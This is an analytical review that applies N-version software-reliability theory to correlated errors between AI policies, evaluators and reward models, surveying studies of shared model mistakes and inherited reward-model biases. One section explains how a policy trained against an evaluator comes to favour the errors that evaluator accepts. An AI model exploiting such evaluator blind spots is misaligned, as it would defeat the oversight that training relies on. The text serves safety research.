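The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose two programs make such internal mistakes independently, at rates a and b, and the correct output is false on a share P₀ of inputs. The mistakes show up as failures at rates of about aP₀ and bP₀. Both show up together at a rate of about abP₀, because the same inputs expose both. The dependency factor is therefore

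abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀.

If the correct output is false on one input in a hundred, the programs fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, whatever the values of a and b. This is why very different pairs of faults had similar factors.

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, masking makes θ zero on most inputs and concentrates the failures on the rest. Masking can happen wherever a program reduces many values to fewer, for example by taking a maximum or choosing between two branches. Knight and Leveson's anti-missile problem combines its conditions this way many times, and Bishop estimates that masking alone could have raised joint failures by a factor of ten to a hundred.

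Little masking was possible in the NASA navigation programs, but two dissimilar faults in the module that detects broken sensors still caused many coincident failures. Bishop thinks both faults tended to show up when a sensor's status changed. A high rate of coincident failure is therefore weak evidence that two programs contain the same mistake, and even weaker evidence that the mistake had a common origin.

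### What testing leaves behind

Testing makes each version more reliable, but it can also make the versions more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended the earlier models to cover this. Let ξ(x, T) be the probability that a randomly chosen version still fails on input x after its developers have tested it with a set of test cases T and fixed every fault that the tests exposed. If each version gets its own randomly chosen set, both still fail on x with probability (E[ξ])², where the average is over possible test sets. If they share one set, the probability is

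E[ξ²] = (E[ξ])² + Var(ξ).

This is Eckhardt and Lee's equation with the choice of tests in place of the choice of input. Suppose every version initially fails on x, and half of all possible test sets would expose the fault. Two versions tested with separately chosen test sets will both still fail on x 25% of the time, compared with 50% if they share a test set.

Sharing tests can still make sense if running them takes little time or money, because the developers can then run both sets on both versions. In this example, that keeps the joint failure rate at 25% and cuts each version's own failure rate from 50% to 25%.

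Which faults testing removes also matters. Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, models a pool of possible mistakes, each of which a given team makes with some probability s. The share of one program's faults that a second program also contains is then

β = Σs² / Σs.

Suppose half of all teams make one particular mistake, and there are ten rarer mistakes that 5% of teams make. The average program then has one fault, and β is 27.5%. If testing removes a random half of the faults from each program separately, β falls to about 14%. If it removes the same faults from both, regardless of how common they are, β stays about the same on average. If it removes all the rare mistakes and leaves the common one, β rises to 50%. Removing only the common mistake would lower β to 5%.

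So testing raises the share of common faults only if it tends to catch the rare ones first. The evidence conflicts. Tests should find faults sooner if they cause failures more often, but in Knight and Leveson's programs Bishop saw little relation between how often a fault caused failures and how many programs contained it. That would leave β roughly constant. In the KFK experiment, however, acceptance testing left nearly all the faults that came from the specification but removed most of the others. One possible reason is that people who write tests from a flawed specification expect the same wrong answers as the programmers.

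Even a small share of common faults eventually limits what a second program can add. If shared and unshared faults cause failures equally often, and the unshared ones do so independently, a pair of programs that each fail at rate p fails together at rate

βp + (1 − β)²p².

When p is large, the second term dominates and the two programs fail almost independently. With β at 1% and p at 10%, a pair fails about 9 times less often than one program, close to the tenfold gain expected under independence. When p falls to one in 10,000, independence would give a 10,000-fold gain, but the gain is about 99. It can never exceed 1/β. Bishop compared this curve with van der Meulen's data on contest programs, where the gain from pairing levelled off at about 100 as the programs improved, consistent with a β of about 1%.

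### From two programs to a policy and its evaluator

Much of this mathematics carries over to a policy and an evaluator. Let prompts take the place of inputs. Let e(x) be the probability that the policy gets prompt x wrong, and a(x) the probability that the evaluator accepts the policy's answer when it is wrong. Then

P(undetected error) = E[e·a] = E[e]·E[a] + Cov(e, a).

This is Littlewood and Miller's equation, where the two methods are producing an answer and judging one. The covariance measures the shared blind spot. In the earlier example of a policy that makes only arithmetic slips, it is the 2.5 percentage points by which the actual rate exceeds the predicted rate.

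The covariance can be positive even if the two models share no ancestry. A long calculation, for example, is hard for almost any model to do or to check, so the failures of unrelated models should overlap somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. The third premise of the argument about related reward models is that shared ancestry adds to this overlap.

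Popov and Littlewood point out that their mathematics for shared tests could also describe anything else that reaches all the teams, including an incorrect instruction, which would make every version fail on the inputs it affects. Training data shared by two models could work in the same way. If both models have to answer the prompts, their joint failure rate would then have three parts: the product of their separate failure rates, an amount due to variation in difficulty, which affects any two models, and an extra amount due to the shared data. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one trained on different data would remove the extra amount, but it would reduce the part due to difficulty only if the new model also found different prompts hard.

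An evaluator, however, judges an answer that the policy has already written instead of answering the prompt itself, and accepting an error is different from making one. A model might solve a problem correctly on its own but accept a fluent wrong solution. Conversely, even when two models fail on the same prompts if both have to answer them, a(x) could be low where e(x) is high, because the policy's most frequent errors might also be its most obvious ones.

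Engineers have long used designs in which one program does the work and another checks it for errors. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, call these designs asymmetric and note that they are more popular than N-version programming and much less controversial. The equation applies to them too, so a developer who knows only how often the program errs and how often the checker misses errors in general can't work out how many of the program's errors the checker will miss.

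The policy also determines which answers the evaluator receives, whereas two programs in an N-version system receive the same inputs and neither affects what the other receives. Wrong answers to a single prompt can be easy or hard to spot. If the policy shifts from an obvious mistake to a plausible one on the same prompts, e(x) stays the same and a(x) rises, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. A false-positive rate measured on one policy's errors may therefore be wrong for another policy, or for the same policy later in training.

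The largest departure from Eckhardt and Lee's model is that training changes the policy in response to the evaluator's verdicts, whereas their program versions are finished before anyone runs them together. Suppose the policy's errors on half of the prompts are arithmetic slips, of which the evaluator accepts 60%, and its errors on the other half are misreadings, of which the evaluator accepts 10%. If the policy starts with a 10% error rate on both halves, e doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero. If training then removes all the misreadings, which the evaluator usually rejects, and leaves the arithmetic slips, the policy's error rate halves to 5%. Undetected errors fall only from 3.5% to 3% of answers, and the share of the policy's errors that the evaluator accepts rises from 35% to 60%. The covariance is now 1.25 percentage points, even if the policy and the evaluator have nothing in common.

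The closest parallel in software is back-to-back testing, in which developers compare two versions' outputs and investigate only when they differ. Popov and Littlewood analyze the worst case, where versions that fail together always give identical wrong answers. Testing then improves each version only on inputs where the other was already right, so the two fail together as often as before. With enough testing, they fail on exactly the same inputs.

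Training a policy against a fixed evaluator can produce worse results than debugging two programs by comparing their outputs. When two programs disagree, a developer can find out which one is wrong and fix it. In training, only the policy changes, even when the evaluator has rejected a correct answer. Popov and Littlewood's worst case also assumes that repairs never introduce new faults, so joint failures can't become more frequent, but a policy can learn to make an error more often if the evaluator accepts it. This can happen whether or not the evaluator is related to the policy, so a comparison meant to isolate the effect of that relationship has to use the policy's errors from before it trained against either evaluator.

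## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they might share more mistakes than the students at two universities did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In 2026, researchers tested this directly by giving the same task to AI coding agents. Multiple-choice benchmarks provide far more data, covering hundreds of models, but shared errors are harder to recognise there because models also agree for reasons that don't indicate a shared weakness.

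### Knight and Leveson's task, written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to five coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write, run and revise code. The agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 models between them. Each model had one attempt in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 in total. The agents also received 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers to a limited precision, but no suggested algorithms.

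As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Most of the other 21 attempts never produced a complete program or crashed immediately. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, compared with six of the 27 student programs. The average program failed on 387 inputs, a little over half the students' average. These results don't show that AI is more reliable than people in general, because later studies with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post comparing the two experiments.

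Two or more of the AI programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independence predicts about 115. The test statistic was 29.2, so luck can't explain the excess. The counts that Ron and colleagues published fit a simple pattern, in which 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared the remaining ten. Sixteen of the 18 failed on nothing else. (This pattern exactly reproduces the number of three-program teams that never failed, and the average failure count of all the teams.)

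One very bad program makes the 3.7-fold excess look mild compared with the tenfold excess of 1986. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and pairs that include it account for about 85 of the 115 predicted coincidences. Without it, the prediction drops to about 31, while the observed number is still 429.

Programs from different vendors or in different languages still failed on the same inputs. Of the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, 87 came from different agents and 81 were in different languages. But the mistake wasn't universal, since none of OpenAI Codex's 11 programs in the final test failed.

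Most of the failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the fifteen conditions require. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but a much smaller circle, whose diameter is the line between the two points farthest apart, would contain all three.

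Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions seem to be among the hard parts, since their meaning is clear. The ambiguous parts were two conditions about angles, where a program could measure either the angle inside a corner or the one outside it. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic but can give different results when the program compares numbers to a limited precision. Some Gemini programs used a different method from the reference program. The students' mistake with cosines also depended on the limited precision.

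These programs would have been worse checks on each other than the students' programs. Based on the pattern above, when one of two programs picked at random from the 48 fails, the other fails on the same input about 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the students' programs. Leaving out the worst AI program raises the AI figure to about 30%.

Voting still helped on average. Over all 17,296 teams of three, mean failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the teams never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy, and it costs much less than hiring three teams of people. But voting reduced mean failures only by a factor of 3, compared with 19 for the students' programs and about 1,250 if failures had been independent. Much of the reduction also comes from outvoting the one bad program.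 Among the other 47, voting reduces mean failures only from 173 to 123.

The experiment covers one task and has one program for each combination of model and language, so another run could give quite different counts. The specification has also been public for decades, so some models may have seen solutions to it in training.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five samples per combination. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had screened their versions. For each problem, they ran the remaining programs on about ten ordinary tests and twenty edge cases, which are inputs at the limits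 of what the problem allows, such as the largest permitted size.

For each pair of programs, the number of tests that both failed was compared with the number expected by chance. The pair's score is the excess over chance divided by its standard deviation. For example, if each program fails three of ten tests, chance predicts 0.9 shared failures, and two programs that fail the same three tests score 3. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, where about two thirds of pairs scored significantly above zero, and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise comes from the number of tests, because the highest possible score is 3 with ten tests and about 4.4 with twenty.

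Nogueira and colleagues also compared the gain in reliability from voting with the gain expected if programs failed independently. They defined reliability as the share of problems on which a program, or a group of voting programs, passes every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for three voting programs and 0.91 for five. With independent failures, five voting programs would have reached roughly 0.95. Voting achieved 43% of the expected gain with three programs and 44% with five.

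The choice of model mattered most. With programs from a single model, voting achieved only 0.27 of the gain with three programs and 0.24 with five, while groups that mixed models achieved 0.44 with either three or five. For all twelve models, a program gained more from being grouped with other models' programs than with more programs from its own model. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. Even so, the most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the better model of the pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, reached alone.

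The researchers inspected about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall properties of a grid, such as its dimensions, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. On another problem, 254 programs used a method too slow for large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. Counting shared failures can therefore understate how many programs share a mistake. Knight and Leveson had also found that programs with the same fault could fail on different inputs.

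The calculation for independent failures treats all of a problem's ordinary tests as equally hard, and likewise all of its edge cases, so differences in difficulty within each category could explain some of the lost benefit. The difference between groups from one model and groups from several is better evidence of a common origin, because both kinds of group faced the same tests.

### How to measure shared errors on a question set

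Most evidence about shared errors comes from benchmarks that put the same multiple-choice questions to many models. Accurate models often match simply because both are right. Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

"Observed" is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share their accuracies alone would produce. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a score of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

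Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Chance predicts that they will both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, or 68 in total. If they are in fact both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, then

k = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

This score doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models gave. If they chose the same wrong option on eight of their ten shared errors, a developer who compared their answers would notice only the other two. If they chose different options on all ten, the developer would notice all of them, but k would be the same.

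Goel and colleagues designed their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, to tell these cases apart. It uses the same formula but counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they match. The expected agreement changes too. For questions with n options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1),

because two models that pick wrong options at random will pick the same one 1/(n − 1) of the time. In the example, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. With eight matching errors the observed agreement is 0.78 and CAPA is 0.37. With none it is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.13.

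The full version of CAPA replaces each model's chosen answer with the probabilities it assigns to all the options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement. CAPA also replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. Using probabilities matters when models are unsure. If one model assigns 51% to the first of two options and the other assigns it 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same.

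CAPA can be positive even when two models err independently on each question. Suppose both models always answer the easy half of the questions correctly. On the hard half, each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Both models score 80% overall, but CAPA is 0.15 because their errors all fall on the hard half. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, and neither CAPA nor error consistency corrects for it.

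### Which models give the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure on more models. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Their data covered 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. On Helm, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

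Random choice is a weak baseline, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone who doesn't know the answer. Tieman and Markou use a better one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They compare how often two models pick the same wrong answer with how often the other 36 models do so on the same question. This adjusts for tempting options but not for differences in question difficulty, because the expected number of joint errors still comes from each model's overall error rate.

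Differences between pairs of models are more informative than the average across pairs, since every pair on a leaderboard answers the same questions. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to find which features of two models predict matching errors. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy also predicted matching errors, even after controlling for these features. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were more likely than two average models to give the same answer when both were wrong, by about 13.5 percentage points on Helm and about 5 on Hugging Face.

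A few pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time, and one of them appears to be an extension of the other that can also handle images. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A match this close suggests a common origin or an error in the data, and it means a developer's name can be an unreliable guide to a model's lineage.

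Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict shared mistakes without knowing the models' lineage. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program shortened two models' responses together, since responses that share patterns compress better as a pair. After allowing for length, the mix of characters, similarity of meaning and the models' accuracy, pairs whose responses differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.22, so the measure explains only about 5% of the variation between pairs. Once the researchers held this measure fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers.

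### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

The link between accuracy and similar mistakes is worrying because developers rely more on AI evaluators as models become too capable for people to check. Goel and colleagues studied this link in 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one.

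Some of this trend may come from weak models guessing. The sample included models as small as 160 million parameters, which can probably do little more than guess on hard ten-option questions, and random guesses don't overlap beyond chance. As models improve they guess less, so any misconceptions they share can affect more of their answers. The trend also depends on the measure. Error consistency and CAPA both rose with accuracy, but a measure that compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy was flat and noisy.

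Fine-tuning to follow instructions seems to contribute, since the trend was steeper among models with this training than among base models, which have only learned to predict text. Goel and colleagues also compared Falcon3 Mamba, which has an unusual architecture, with conventional models of similar size and accuracy. The base versions of two conventional models, Falcon3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, had a CAPA of 0.04. Their instruction-tuned versions had a CAPA of 0.17, higher than the 0.11 between the instruction-tuned versions of Falcon3 and Falcon3 Mamba, which come from the same developer. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. With so few models, the evidence is weak, but the possibility matters for reward models, which often start from instruction-tuned models.

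Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. But most of its 2024 models are open and none is a frontier model, while most of its 2026 models are closed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being newer from that of being larger or closed. Agreement among frontier models also rose from 0.104 in 2025 to 0.222 in 2026, but each figure is based on at most ten pairs. The study compares models with human readers, so its scores measure agreement in general, not shared errors.

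*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The correlation is hard to interpret, because forecasters who know nothing about each other all err in the same direction when something surprising happens. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors. A fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same questions.

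Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in AI-written programs, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest similarity score of any pair, 0.80, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. This may be because weak models all make the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method that is too slow, and strong models avoid them. On multiple-choice questions, a weak model that doesn't know the answer can guess, which scatters its errors. The direction of the trend could therefore depend on the kind of task.

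The overlap between pairs of models doesn't determine how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 models were all wrong on 5.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers. That was about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the overlap between pairs. On 130 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. But multiple choice can hide a gap in knowledge that every model shares. These questions have four options, so if even 20 of the models had guessed at random, all 20 would have been wrong on only about 0.3% of questions.

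None of the 2026 studies repeats Goel and colleagues' comparison on current frontier models. The trend in that comparison is well supported for the open models of 2024 and early 2025 on multiple-choice questions, but uncertain beyond that.

### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Goel and colleagues concluded that question difficulty was not the main reason models' mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. They sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found nearly the same average similarity at each level, with a slight rise for the hardest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides similar evidence. In one group of frontier models, deviation scores correlated at 0.90 across 62 questions, and at 0.84 after the researchers controlled for each question's average deviation.

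Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, ran a more demanding test on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. In this approach, the probability that model j is right on item i is

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as an item of its own, so their version can allow for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions. They then measured how far the models' remaining errors correlated.

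When the analysis assumed that every item was equally difficult, the models looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When it allowed difficulty to vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. One plausible interpretation is that the models share little except an inability to answer hard questions.

Jo and colleagues' next experiment undermines that conclusion. They applied the method to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably share much of their training data and design, and found almost no correlation. When they added other companies' models, a correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. The method estimates how hard each question is from the sampled models' answers. If all of those models have the same misconception, the method treats the affected questions as hard and finds no correlation. It is therefore least able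 to detect errors that every model in the sample shares. Goel and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because they also defined a hard question as one that few models answered correctly.

Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of questions and abilities can explain any pattern of answers, leaving no correlation unexplained. Even researchers who use more refined statistics therefore have to decide which causes of agreement to discount when they test whether AI models make the same mistakes.

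The Hugging Face data allow a firmer conclusion because they include many more developers. When Jo and colleagues estimated two kinds of ability for each model instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. The clusters seemed to follow the models' developers and families, and didn't correspond to strengths in particular subjects. At least some of the overlap in these models' mistakes comes from common origins.

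Whether replacing one of two models would reduce the mistakes they share depends on why they share them. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, programs from several vendors got the circle conditions wrong, but the Codex programs handled them correctly, so only some replacements would have helped.

### How much a different model family changes

Related models seem to share more errors than unrelated ones, but the difference isn't always visible. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi estimation, or rough numerical guesses about unfamiliar quantities. After the researchers removed the effect of the answer's size, two models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation. Repeated answers from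 the same models scattered independently around each question's average error, so averaging more of them would remove the scatter but not the shared error.

Even where family makes a clear difference to the correlation, the effect on undetected errors can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge whether the same claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

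P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the excess. If both models accept 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 means they both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. They read each model's verdict from its internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs accepted slightly more than same-family pairs, 8.9% against 8.4%, even though their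 errors were again less correlated. A partner from a different family can be less accurate, which cancels the benefit of less correlated errors.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking whether both models are from the same family. The test used fixed claims that neither model had written, but Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's answers.

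## What a reward model takes over from its base model

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from models that answer questions. A reward model has been through a further round of training, on human preferences. If that training overwrote what the model had learned before, it would matter little which model a developer started from. (Researchers call this starting point the base model, even when it has already learned to follow instructions.)

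### How a base model becomes a reward model

The new final layer that turns a language model into a reward model is very simple. It takes the list of a few thousand numbers in which the network represents the text, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

Here h is the list after the model has read prompt x and response y, and w is the set of new weights, the only ones that don't come from the base model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues built reward models this way from 40 chat models in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025).

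If m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the training loss for a pair of responses as

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m).

Each training pair pushes the scores of its two responses apart with a strength of 1 − σ(m), where m is the preferred response's score minus the other's. This strength is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the preferred response is two points ahead, and 0.02 when it is four points ahead. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes the model very little. Rankings that no pair tests change only as a side effect of other changes, so they depend heavily on the base model.

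Many developers also restrict how much of the network can change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and train a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 32, the two thin matrices together have about 1.6% as many entries as the original.

### Love and freedom

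Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for biases that survive this training. They took prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the response, which gave a complete ranking without sampling answers. Christian and several of the same colleagues had introduced this method in 2025, when they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

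The 2026 study covered ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. It used 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled to measure values in text. One dictionary lists words for agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

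For answers about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma ones ranked communion words higher than the Llama ones did. For answers about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama ones had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

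Results from the other dictionary, which covers moral concepts, are harder to interpret. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about authority higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing. A reward model that scores a word highly in answer to both questions may favour the word regardless of the question.

Size could explain part of the difference between the two groups, because three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama ones has more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama assigned to the same words. Agency words ranked higher with Llama and communion words with Gemma, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

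They also asked what reward would turn one language model into the other. When developers train a policy on a reward and penalise it for moving away from its starting point, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. Working backwards, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward that leads from one to the other. The raw ratio exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

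score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores about 0.000003, while one that rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48. By this measure, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of the families' instruction-tuned models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so the difference doesn't seem to disappear in larger models.

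### How much preference data it takes to overcome a leaning

Public reward models differ in both base model and training recipe, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the small Gemma and Llama models, with identical preference data and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and used each copy to rank the whole vocabulary for the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

In training on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stayed roughly constant until the end of training. The preference data raised scores for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma reward model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama one, which brought the two models closer but did not close the gap.

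The researchers varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the pairs made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 or more to overcome the gap. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 comparisons for a task.

Even 100,000 pairs may be too few. A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the other two did not close with the largest dataset. Two public reward models from another group still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

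These runs show that the base model matters even when the preference data are the same, but the threshold of 100,000 is rough because it comes from one prompt, two kinds of value and single training runs. The researchers also used LoRA, which may overwrite less of the base model than training every weight would.

Another option is to give the reward model a pretraining stage of its own. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reward model first learns to tell whether two responses came from the same language model, using a large synthetic collection of outputs from many models. It then learns from a small set of human rankings. The 7-billion-parameter version predicted preferences on science and engineering tasks with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward models. The added stage provides much more data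 relevant to scoring, but that data still comes from existing language models, so it could pass on tendencies they share.

### Architecture, data and starting weights

Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, pretraining data and weights, so the runs above can't show which of these the leaning comes from. Other experiments separate some of these factors, mostly in small language models.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how much pretraining and later fine-tuning influence a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own usual instruction data and on each other's, three times per combination. Then they measured 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which mentioning an arbitrary number shifts a later estimate. Pretraining had the larger influence. The models' bias profiles grouped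 by pretrained model more than by instruction data, although the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, the scores were 0.10 for pretraining, 0.03 for instruction data and 0.01 for random groups.

Models trained on the same data seem to make similar predictions even when their architectures differ. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models with three architectures: the standard transformer and two alternatives called Mamba and RWKV. All three were trained on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 steps, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the same words correlated at 0.93 or more, whether or not they had the same architecture. But three simple properties, such as how common a word is and how often it follows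 the preceding words, explained up to 98% of the variation in these predictions. The high correlation therefore mostly reflects regularities of English that any competent model learns, and it doesn't show whether the models also share rarer, stranger mistakes.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two models distribute their attention over the words of a document. Models from different laboratories with the same architecture but different data had a similarity of 0.79, hardly more than the 0.76 for models from different laboratories with different data and tokenizers. A pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version had a similarity of 0.97. Sharing pretrained weights seems to make two models much more alike than sharing only an architecture does.

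"Starting weights" can mean the random numbers a network has before pretraining or the weights it has afterwards. A reward model and a policy built from the same model share the second kind, which carries the whole history of pretraining with it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much that history matters. They trained small models together up to some point, then let them continue separately on the same remaining data in different orders. Compared with models trained separately from the beginning, the share of disagreement lost was about

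0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445.

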